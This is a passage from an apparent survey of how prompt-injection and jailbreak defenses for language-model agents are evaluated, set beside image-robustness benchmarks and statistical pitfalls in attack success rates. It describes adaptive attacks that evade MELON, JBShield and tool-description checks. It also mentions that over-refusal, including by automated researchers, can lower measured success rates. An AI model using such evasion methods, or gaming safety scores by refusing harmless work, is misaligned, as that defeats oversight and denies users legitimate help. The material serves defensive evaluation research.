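MetaSecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. For the two prompting defenses, Nasr and colleagues contrast a static ASR "as low as 1%" with an adaptive ASR above 95%. In the table, the 1% appears only for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static template succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even the static test showed almost no benefit on that model.

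The template attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so even a defense that did nothing would have scored a perfect 0% attack success rate. The search attack is more informative. It succeeded in 75% of cases on the undefended model, but only 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. With 80 cases, these drops are too large to be chance. Nasr and his colleagues expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

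PIGuard was the most resistant filter, with an adaptive ASR of 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also blocked legitimate work, reducing the share of users' tasks the agent completed from 74% without a defense to 39%. Some of its resistance may therefore come from blocking too much text of any kind, and a version tuned to block fewer harmless texts could be easier to attack.

The tests of the remaining four defenses used other benchmarks and attacks. Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack also succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The original evaluation of Data Sentinel reported that it missed almost no attacks. The new attack got past the detector every time, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. Language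 models trained to resist one kind of attack have often been vulnerable to another.

Knowing how a defense works can help an attacker, as the results for MELON show. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. With access to the paper and code, it succeeded 95% of the time, because it generated injections that acted in the first of MELON's two runs and stayed inactive in the second.

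As with the image re-evaluations, the number of broken defenses doesn't give a failure rate for defenses in general, because Nasr and his colleagues chose the twelve to cover a range of techniques. Carlini and Tramèr worked on both sets of re-evaluations, so the results are not fully independent.

### The human contest

Nasr and his colleagues also ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and they beat all 40 challenges, which were built from AgentDojo cases. Contestants wrote a text for the agent to read, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again, without being told whether a defense was running.

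The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. Contestants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the contestants, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack. Automated search was thus roughly as good as a capable individual but clearly worse than a large group of people, which is what a deployed system faces.

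Most submissions failed, even on challenges that at least one contestant solved. With one version of Gemini, 11.1% of submissions worked when there was no defense and 0.4% worked against MELON. MELON evidently made successful injections much harder for a typical contestant to find, although they still existed. Spotlighting showed no such effect, and on four of the six models, submissions worked more often with it than without it. The contest did not control which contestants attempted which challenges, so this is only weak evidence that Spotlighting made the models more vulnerable.

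### How this differs from gradient masking

Defensive distillation removed the gradients that led to adversarial examples but not the examples themselves. Most of the twelve language-model defenses don't hide gradients. Adding a sentence to a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and the gradient attack on RPO worked almost as well as the attack that trained a language model. Many of the warning signs for image defenses, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, are therefore of little use here.

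The gap between measured and worst-case attack success rate (ASR) exists because designers write the prompt, or train the model or filter, using a known set of attacks and then test the defense on attacks of the same kind. Networks trained on FGSM images failed in a similar way. Nasr et al. found that the same types of attack worked on models with and without the prompting defenses, so attackers didn't need a special method to get around them.

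Something like gradient masking can still happen if a system returns the same refusal to every failed attempt. The responses then don't show which attempts came close, so a search can't use them to improve, much as PGD can't improve an attack when the gradient is zero. Nasr and his colleagues got around this by having a second language model grade each failure from 1 to 10.

The clearest evidence of fitting comes from comparing one fixed attack with another. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) tested existing defenses on 882 AgentDojo cases using several fixed templates. The table gives ASR on Gemini 2.5 Flash for an older, widely known template and a newer one that imitates a user message.

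| Defense | Older template | Newer template |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 33.0% |
| Spotlighting | 1.9% | 34.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 1.6% | 28.3% |
| Data Sentinel | 1.1% | 26.1% |
| PromptGuard | 1.4% | 19.8% |

An evaluator who used only the older template could report an ASR below 2% for each of these defenses. The undefended model's ASR is just as low, and He et al. suspect that its developers had trained it on attacks of this type. On the newer template, Spotlighting does not lower the ASR, and PromptGuard stops less than half of the attacks that succeed without it.

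Newer models have made some static tests almost useless. In *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026), a standard AgentDojo template succeeded against GPT-5.4 without any defense 0.2% of the time. Attacks on the same undefended model succeeded 53.3% of the time on the travel tasks of DTap, a 2026 benchmark whose attacks come from an AI agent instead of fixed templates. The tasks differ as well as the attacks, but the AgentDojo figure doesn't show that GPT-5.4 resists prompt injection. *RATION* switched to the older GPT-4.1 for AgentDojo because so few attacks succeeded on GPT-5.4 that a defense had almost nothing to prevent.

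Jailbreak scores can also fall sharply when the attack adapts to the model. *aiXamine* (2026) rates models from 0 to 100 on how well they resist attack. On one set of known jailbreaks, Claude 4.5 scores 99.5, GPT-5 98.8 and Gemini 3 94.9. Under PAIR, in which an attacking model revises its prompts after seeing the target's replies, they score 96, 75 and 20. The gap between Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 grows from less than five points to 76. Adaptive attacks don't lower every score, though. Two Qwen3.5 models score 98 and 99 under PAIR.

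### JBShield

JBShield is a case in which the designers did run an adaptive test. It looks at a language model's internal activations and computes two scores for each prompt. One measures how strongly the activations indicate a harmful request, and the other how strongly they indicate a jailbreak. JBShield flags a prompt p only if both scores exceed their thresholds:

$$\text{flag}(p) = \mathbf{1}\{\,s_{\text{toxic}}(p) > \tau_{\text{toxic}}\ \text{ and }\ s_{\text{jailbreak}}(p) > \tau_{\text{jailbreak}}\,\}$$

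JBShield's designers attacked it with an optimizer modified to lower the first score and raise the second, and reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B. But raising the second score can't help an attacker get past this rule, because a prompt passes if either score is below its threshold.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked JBShield again with a different objective. Their attack lowered the toxic score, left the jailbreak score alone, and suppressed the model's internal tendency to refuse. Across five settings, it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at best. It succeeded up to 30.7% of the time against JBShield's second component, which intervenes in the model instead of only flagging prompts. Recalibrating the defense with 10 to 50 example prompts didn't stop the attack.

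The attack was not obvious. Derya and Sunar went through three versions, and the simpler ones did not beat the detector consistently.

Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement that measures the refusal signal at several layers and word positions, giving 15 numbers per prompt. It flags prompts whose numbers differ from those of ordinary requests, whether harmless or harmful. Their best attack on it, with full knowledge of the defense, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They argue that an attacker faces a conflict, since a jailbreak has to suppress the refusal signal and evading the detector requires that signal to look normal. This argument supports the defense better than a low score alone would, but the 7% still comes from an adaptive attack run by the defense's own designers, as JBShield's 0% did. Earlier researchers had bypassed detectors that apply the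 same statistical test to raw activations.

### Defenses that held in their designers' adaptive tests

AttriGuard protects an agent by testing whether commands in untrusted data caused its tool calls. Whenever the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard rewrites the untrusted data to remove the commands but keep the facts, then runs the agent again. It allows the call only if the agent proposes an equivalent one. Suppose a user wants a summary of today's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward a passport number. After AttriGuard rewrites that message as a neutral description, the agent should no longer propose forwarding anything, so AttriGuard blocks the original call.

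AttriGuard's designers tested the defense with an adapted version of the search attack by Nasr and colleagues. They gave the attacker a description of the defense and a record of what it had blocked. The test covered 61 AgentDojo cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a budget of 200 or 500 queries per case.

| Defense | Static ASR | 200 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
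| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

PromptArmor, MELON and AttriGuard all have a static ASR of 0%, but their adaptive ASRs range from 6.6% to 90.2%. On Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard's adaptive ASR was 9.8% with 200 queries. These results are much better than those of any defense in the study by Nasr and colleagues. The larger budget on Gemini produced no additional breaks.

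The true rate could well be higher than 6.6%, which is four successes in 61 cases and is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 16%. The adaptive test also used a stricter setting of AttriGuard than the main experiments, so the utility in the main results was measured on a weaker version. In a separate comparison on GPT-4.1 mini, the stricter setting lowered utility by about three percentage points.

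The attack may have been weak. He and his colleagues also ran it on MetaSecAlign and succeeded in 24.6% of cases, while Nasr and his colleagues had succeeded in 96%. The earlier study's larger budget of 800 queries can't explain most of the difference, because half of its successful attacks needed 37 queries or fewer. The two teams used different samples of AgentDojo cases, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the much lower success rate on MetaSecAlign suggests that the attack could also be missing breaks in other defenses.

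RATION limits what an agent can do during a task instead of inspecting what it reads. Before the task begins, a language model turns the user's request into rules, such as a permitted email recipient or a maximum payment. RATION also sets limits based on records of similar tasks, including which tools the agent normally needs and how many calls it makes. A simple program then checks every tool call, blocks those that break a rule, and makes the agent reconsider when the totals become unusually high.

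Du and colleagues, at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, tested their defense RATION with adaptive attacks on DTap's telecom tasks. The attack success rate (ASR) was 6.4% under the benchmark's own attacks, 12.0% under PAIR and 15.7% under a search attack based on that of Nasr and colleagues. Most of the successful adaptive attacks had altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which the stated threat model treats as trusted. After the team added a check that restores the original descriptions, the ASR fell to 1.2% under both PAIR and search. A repair made in response to particular attacks can easily fit only those attacks, but this check undoes any change to the descriptions, so it should be harder to get around than a filter trained on examples. Nobody outside the team has yet reported an attack on the repaired version.

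Du et al. also tested AttriGuard and measured an ASR of 2.5% on AgentDojo, close to what its designers, He et al., had reported. Across all of DTap, AttriGuard only lowered the ASR from 38.7% to 26.6%, while RATION lowered it to 16.5%. On Agent Security Bench, Du et al. measured an ASR of 36.7% for AttriGuard, where He et al. had reported 0%. The two teams used different models and attack templates, and He et al. had excluded some kinds of attack from AttriGuard's scope. Du et al. also had a competing defense to promote. But none of these attacks were adapted to AttriGuard, so much of its apparent protection was lost with just a change of benchmark.

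### CaMeL and security by design

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, a defense that restricts what injected text can do instead of trying to recognize attacks. CaMeL writes a plan from the user's request before the agent has read any untrusted data. A separate model that can't take actions then reads the data, and fixed rules limit where the results may go. A malicious email might change what a summary says, but it can't add a step to the plan that sends money.

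Nasr and his colleagues excluded CaMeL and similar defenses from their study because, in most of their selected cases, injected text could not affect the plan, so the attack was certain to fail. This is a sound reason and a point in the design's favor, but it also means that CaMeL was not tested against the attack that broke the other defenses. Five of the researchers who ran the attacks had also helped invent CaMeL. The team suggested that a useful test would focus on tasks where the agent must choose its next step based on what it reads.

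Those are also the tasks that CaMeL handles badly. He and his colleagues measured a static ASR of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDojo, but the agent completed 38% of users' tasks, compared with 58% without a defense. The average task took 165 seconds instead of 11. Du and his colleagues tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks that require the agent to change its plans. The ASR was 0.2%, but the agent completed none of the users' tasks, even without an attack.

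On DTap, Du and his colleagues measured an attack success rate of 28.4% against CaMeL. They tested another team's version, which only approximates CaMeL's data tracking, so the result doesn't show a break of the original. It suggests that CaMeL's guarantee depends on a faithful implementation, which may be difficult to build for a large and varied set of tools.

### Frontier models on FAR.AI's leaderboard

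Some commercial models have also held up in tests by outsiders. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four of them on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of the five areas.

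| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

All four models faced the same attacks, so the very large difference between the two pairs is real. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either.

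The test was static, however. Timm and his colleagues deliberately excluded every method that searches against a live target, and the experts did not tune their combinations to any one model. But they avoided one weakness of older static tests by mostly writing new versions of known techniques instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have already blocked well-known prompts.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". If the 1,000 were a fair sample, then with 95% confidence, at most about 0.4% of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. But there are more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks could still exist. A jailbreak that works on half of the requests would not count as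 universal.

FAR.AI credits the stronger models' results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, and recommends combining input and output filters with monitors of the model's reasoning and internal signals. Nasr and his colleagues had found that stacking filters did not stop their adaptive attacks. Both findings can be right, since the filters in the earlier study were mostly small public classifiers, and large companies can afford much better ones. Only an adaptive attack on the layered systems could show how much of the improvement would remain.

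More recent models still fail occasionally against known attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests models with jailbreaks from public competitions. In November 2026, it reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are not comparable with the ASRs of Nasr and colleagues, whose search attack could make hundreds of attempts at each target.

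## Studies of attack success rate as a measurement

An attack success rate (ASR) based on one attempt measures something different from an ASR based on hundreds. Researchers have dealt with such differences for image models by agreeing on a standard attack and on tests that expose weak attacks, but for language models they have so far mostly explained why published rates are hard to compare.

### AutoAttack

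Because PGD can fail with a badly chosen step size, Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. It runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size and maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss.
2. Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, once for each of nine wrong labels.
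3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary.
4. Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses only the model's output scores.

APGD starts with a step twice as large as the perturbation bound. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point found so far.

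The loss in the second attack, the difference of logits ratio, fixes the problem that defensive distillation caused:

$$\text{DLR loss} = \frac{z_{\text{other}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

The numerator of the DLR loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, and the denominator is the largest logit minus the third largest. If the logits are 10, 8 and 3 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/7. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the loss, so large logits can't make the gradient round to zero. On one CIFAR-10 model whose cross-entropy gradients had almost all vanished, APGD-CE left accuracy at 79.67%, while targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to 41.16%.

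Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. It measured lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them, by more than ten percentage points for 13. On the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of the designers' figure, which they had obtained using PGD with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also modified AutoAttack to average over randomness and ran nine tests on randomized models. It measured lower accuracy than reported in all nine.

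No single attack in AutoAttack would have been enough. Against a k-Winners-Take-All model, FAB broke no images, but Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. On another model, Square Attack reduced accuracy only to 71.43%, while targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to 0.53%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses but don't claim that it finds the worst case.

### RobustBench and its current leaders

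The public ranking RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *RobustBench* excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimization loop on each input, because these features usually make standard attacks fail without adding much robustness.

RobustBench also automates a manual check for gradient masking. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks, the program warns that the result may be unreliable. The k-Winners-Take-All model prompted this rule. Its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered that to 7.4%.

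On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255, RobustBench currently ranks an adversarially trained network from 2024 first, with 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on ordinary images. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under the same attack. Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models in this ranking in *VanillaBench*, none published after 2024.

The ranking uses the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other valid attack. This matters for four entries that add a component to a model already on the list. One adds a neural ODE, a layer defined by a differential equation. The other three use MeanSparse, which removes small deviations from the average in the network's internal values. The figures in the fourth row come from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking.

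| Added component | Original model, AutoAttack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on the current leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the fourth-ranked model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Each component raised the AutoAttack score, but another attack brought accuracy below that of the original model. For the neural ODE, adversarial examples transferred from the original model were enough. For MeanSparse, the attackers used APGD with BPDA. Some of the final differences are under one point and could come from the extra attacks on the modified models, so they don't prove that the components did harm. But after these attacks, there was no evidence of the improvement that AutoAttack had measured.

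RobustBench's automatic warning marks the neural ODE entry but not the MeanSparse ones. The AutoAttack column alone can still mislead researchers. Bunzel names MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model because of its 75.28% score, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the 73.71% model first.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues the opposite, that the test is unrealistically strong. At a bound of 8/255, simple detectors can recognize AutoAttack's images almost every time, so these attacks would rarely succeed in practice. However, AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, and Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attacks on ten detectors showed that attacks designed to do so can succeed much more often.

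### Tests for weak attacks

A good way to test an attack is to give it a problem with a known solution. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) does this with a binarization test. For each image, the test replaces the defended network's last layer with a two-class layer. It trains this layer to put points very close to the image in one class and a point farther away, but still within the allowed bound, in the other. The farther point is an adversarial example by construction. The evaluator then runs the attack from the defense's original evaluation on the modified network. If the attack often fails to find an adversarial example, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

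Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen defenses that later attacks had broken. For eleven of them, the original attacks failed the test and the stronger attacks that had broken the defenses passed. The test would therefore have exposed most of these evaluations before publication, without anyone inventing the stronger attack first. It would have missed the other two. Passing the test also doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough, because the original network's adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones.

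Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), looked for signs of trouble in the attack's own run. They proposed six automatic indicators and matched them with repairs:

| Indicator | What it detects |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes a lot under tiny random shifts of the input |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a different point |
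| Incomplete optimization | The loss was still improving when the attack stopped |
| Transfer failure | The attack beat a stand-in model, but its examples fail on the real one |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change |

Silent success is a simple programming mistake. PGD can find an adversarial example at step 30, step past it, and return a harmless image at step 100. Returning the best point instead of the last one fixes this. An evaluator can use the other indicators to choose a remedy, such as BPDA for missing gradients or more steps for an unfinished search. Like the manual signs, they can reveal a failed attack but can't prove that an attack found every adversarial example.

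### Certified robustness

A certificate proves that no allowed change alters the model's answer, without searching for such a change. Suppose the correct label leads by a margin of 3 + 2a − b, where a and b are changes to two pixels and neither can exceed 0.5 in size. The margin can't fall below 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so no attack within the 0.5 limit, including any not yet invented, can change the answer.

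For a deep network, a verifier can carry such ranges from layer to layer. These ranges are usually wider than the values the network can take, so the proof may fail for an image that is robust. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. On MNIST with a bound of 0.3, Croce and Hein's attacks reduced one model's accuracy to 93.96%, and its certified accuracy is 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two.

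Such precision comes with lower accuracy on harder images. RobustBench lists a certified CIFAR-10 network with 32.24% provable accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, but only 44.73% accuracy on unperturbed images. Its accuracy under attack is less than half that of the leading network, which has no proof of robustness.

Randomized smoothing is a method that works for larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), classified many noisy copies of an image and took the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, which must be above one half, no change can alter the result if its L2 size is below

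$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. In practice the defender estimates p from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

The guarantee holds only for the stated kind and size of change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and changing each by 8/255 amounts to an L2 distance of 1.74. A certificate with R = 1.16 doesn't cover that change, even though it may be invisible. It also doesn't cover rotating the image or placing a sticker over part of it. Rando and colleagues see little hope of extending such proofs to jailbreaks, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful reply and the attacker can write any text.

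### When two attack success rates are comparable

Without proofs of robustness, claims about the robustness of language models depend on comparing measured attack success rates (ASRs). In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and what the attacker is allowed to do.

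They say two ASRs are comparable if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, means the underlying probabilities make sense to compare. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. The second, measurement validity, means each ASR accurately estimates the probability it is supposed to estimate.

One of their examples is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on the model Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation, which changes only the settings for sampling the model's replies, had an ASR of 89%. GCG, which uses gradients to write an adversarial suffix, had an ASR of 31%. But the first method sampled eight replies at each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392, while GCG got only one reply. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding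 at least once in 392 independent tries, so the two figures can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the suffixes GCG produced along the way, so that both methods get the same number of tries.

They then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent Llama 2 7B 160 unmodified requests, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks on the same requests, the best reached 88% on this model and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new jailbreak should clearly have to beat simple repetition.

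Those 160 requests also had a validity problem, because many were harmless. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities and found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A high ASR on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety.

### Judge error

Even with good requests, the judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per request, the expected measurement is

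$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies about 80% of each model's replies correctly. The measured rates would still be 46% and 60% if the judge had a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference, so they recommend reporting its errors separately for each model and each jailbreak.

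False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. With a true attack success rate of 1%, a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%, the measured success rate is about 3.9%, and roughly three quarters of the counted successes are false.

A defense can also lower its measured ASR by exploiting the judge's errors. Rando and colleagues point out that a defense could use the judge itself as an output filter and block every reply the judge calls harmful. The measured ASR would then be zero, even if harmful replies that the judge fails to recognize still got through. The same problem can occur less obviously whenever a filter and a judge are similar. Attacks can also fool judges, which may make a strong attack look weak.

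### Small samples and inconsistent setups

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines sources of noise throughout the evaluation, from the choice of requests to the judge. Common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 requests, and some studies use as few as 40 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 45%, a researcher would need about 1,600 requests for each measurement, assuming separate samples.

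Choosing the best of many noisy results adds a bias. Suppose 20 versions of a defense all have a true ASR of 50%, and a researcher tests each on a separate sample of 150 requests. The lowest of the 20 scores will be about 42% on average. Testing the version with that score again on new requests would reveal the bias.

Small technical choices matter too. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B in several ways that a careful researcher might choose:

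| Setup | ASR |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended prompt format | 77% |
| Same, with model weights stored at 8-bit precision | 71% |
| Prompt format from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

None of these changes is meant as a defense. But if a team measured its defense at 8-bit precision and took the undefended ASR from a paper that used the Hugging Face format, it could report a 14-point improvement from a defense that did nothing. In another test, mishandling the invisible characters for spaces lowered GCG's ASR by 28%. Such errors are hard to notice because the attack still runs and sometimes succeeds.

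### Attempt budgets

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt on a target succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 1% and k = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A defense with a 1% ASR could therefore be nearly useless against a patient attacker. But an average of 1% over many targets doesn't imply this result, because the targets may differ:

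| How a 1% average arises | ASR with 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every target breaks 1% of the time | 87% |
| Half the targets break 2% of the time, the rest never | 49% |
| A tenth of the targets break 10% of the time, the rest never | 10% |
| One target in a hundred always breaks, the rest never | 1% |

If attempts on each target are independent, 87% is the highest possible figure for a 1% average. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of uneven targets when they made a model's replies more random. The average success rate per attempt hardly changed except at the most random settings, but more requests gained a small chance of success, so the success rate over 49 attempts rose sharply.

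Attempts on the same target may not be independent either. A model set to always give the same reply to identical requests will refuse the two-hundredth if it refused the first. A company may block an account after a few suspicious requests, which makes later attempts less likely to work. An attacker who learns from failures makes later attempts more likely to work, and can exceed the 87%.

### First-turn and multi-round attacks in "Adaptive Adversaries"

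*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from further rounds. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which an AI agent does a task and an attacker controls part of what it reads. In one, the agent decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes the rebuttal to the reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 runs. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw all earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round.

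| Defender | ASR, first round only | ASR, up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives slightly higher rates for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. In both versions, a test that stopped after the first round would have found almost no successful attacks. The ASR was still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more.

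Repeated attempts could produce these figures even if the attackers learned nothing. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time, close to Gemini's 16.8%. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a comparison on three scenarios with the same limit of 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 runs when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and in none when they could not. Learning from failures evidently accounted for most of the attackers' success in those scenarios.

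In another comparison, the defender's memory also lowered the ASR, from 57.4% when the defender forgot each round to 31.5% when it remembered the conversation. Researchers who publish an ASR should therefore report what each side can remember, along with the number of attempts.

Jain and colleagues also replayed the inputs from 62 successful attack runs as a fixed test. The inputs worked again in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally worked on, but in only 11.8% of trials on the other two. A static collection of attacks found on one model can therefore make another model look much safer than it would be against a live attacker.

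The ranking of the two models depended on which attacks counted as successful. Under the main rule, which mostly ignored protected information that appeared inside a refusal, Opus had a lower ASR than GPT-5.4 (7.9% versus 9.5%). Under a broader rule that counted protected information anywhere in the output, Opus had the higher ASR (15.2% versus 10.8%). Both differences are small enough to be chance. The broader rule also counts cases in which the agent only repeated a string that the attacker had supplied.

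The models differed much more in individual scenarios than on average. In a follow-up with 60 runs per model and scenario, the false rebuttal worked on Gemini 26 times and never on Opus. In a scenario about protecting a previous user's password, attackers succeeded against Opus 30 times and Gemini 3 times. Changing the mix of scenarios could therefore reverse the ranking of the two models.

### Over-refusal

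Robust image classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 12.0 percentage points lower accuracy than the best ordinary classifier, and 7.6 points lower than ordinary models with the same or a similar design. For language models, the corresponding drawback is often over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

Over-refusal can lower ASR without making the model any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If a defense refuses a random share r of all requests, then for a single attempt

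$$\text{ASR}_{\text{new}} = (1-r)\cdot\text{ASR}_{\text{old}}$$

Refusing half of all requests cuts ASR from 40% to 20%, but it also turns away half of the users with harmless questions. ASR alone doesn't distinguish this from a defense that reaches 20% while refusing few harmless requests. Automated researchers have also found that they can lower ASR this way.

Random refusals also offer less protection against repeated attempts than the single-attempt ASR suggests. If they halve each independent attempt's chance of success from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts falls only from 87% to 63%.

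Evaluators should therefore report the share of harmless requests refused beside every ASR, both with and without the defense and at the same settings. Many defenses have an adjustable threshold, so for a fair comparison, evaluators should set the thresholds so that every defense refuses the same share of harmless requests, then compare ASRs. Otherwise a defense may have the lowest ASR only because it refuses more requests of every kind.

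The choice of harmless requests matters as much as the choice of attacks. Easy questions about cooking won't reveal a filter that reacts to violent words. Beyer and colleagues recommend requests that look dangerous but clearly aren't, such as how to pop a balloon by stabbing it. They found that the datasets with good examples of this kind were small, while larger ones were often too easy or included requests a developer might reasonably want to refuse. Testing on more data would take little compute, since each harmless request needs only one reply and no attack.

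Jain and colleagues checked for over-refusal in a public competition based on their benchmark. The median team's defense gave a helpful answer to 96.6% of harmless requests on the first attempt. But those requests came from ten practice scenarios, while the final attacks used the other 21. A defense could have refused too many harmless requests in the attack scenarios without lowering that score.

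## Experiments with automated researchers scored on safety benchmarks

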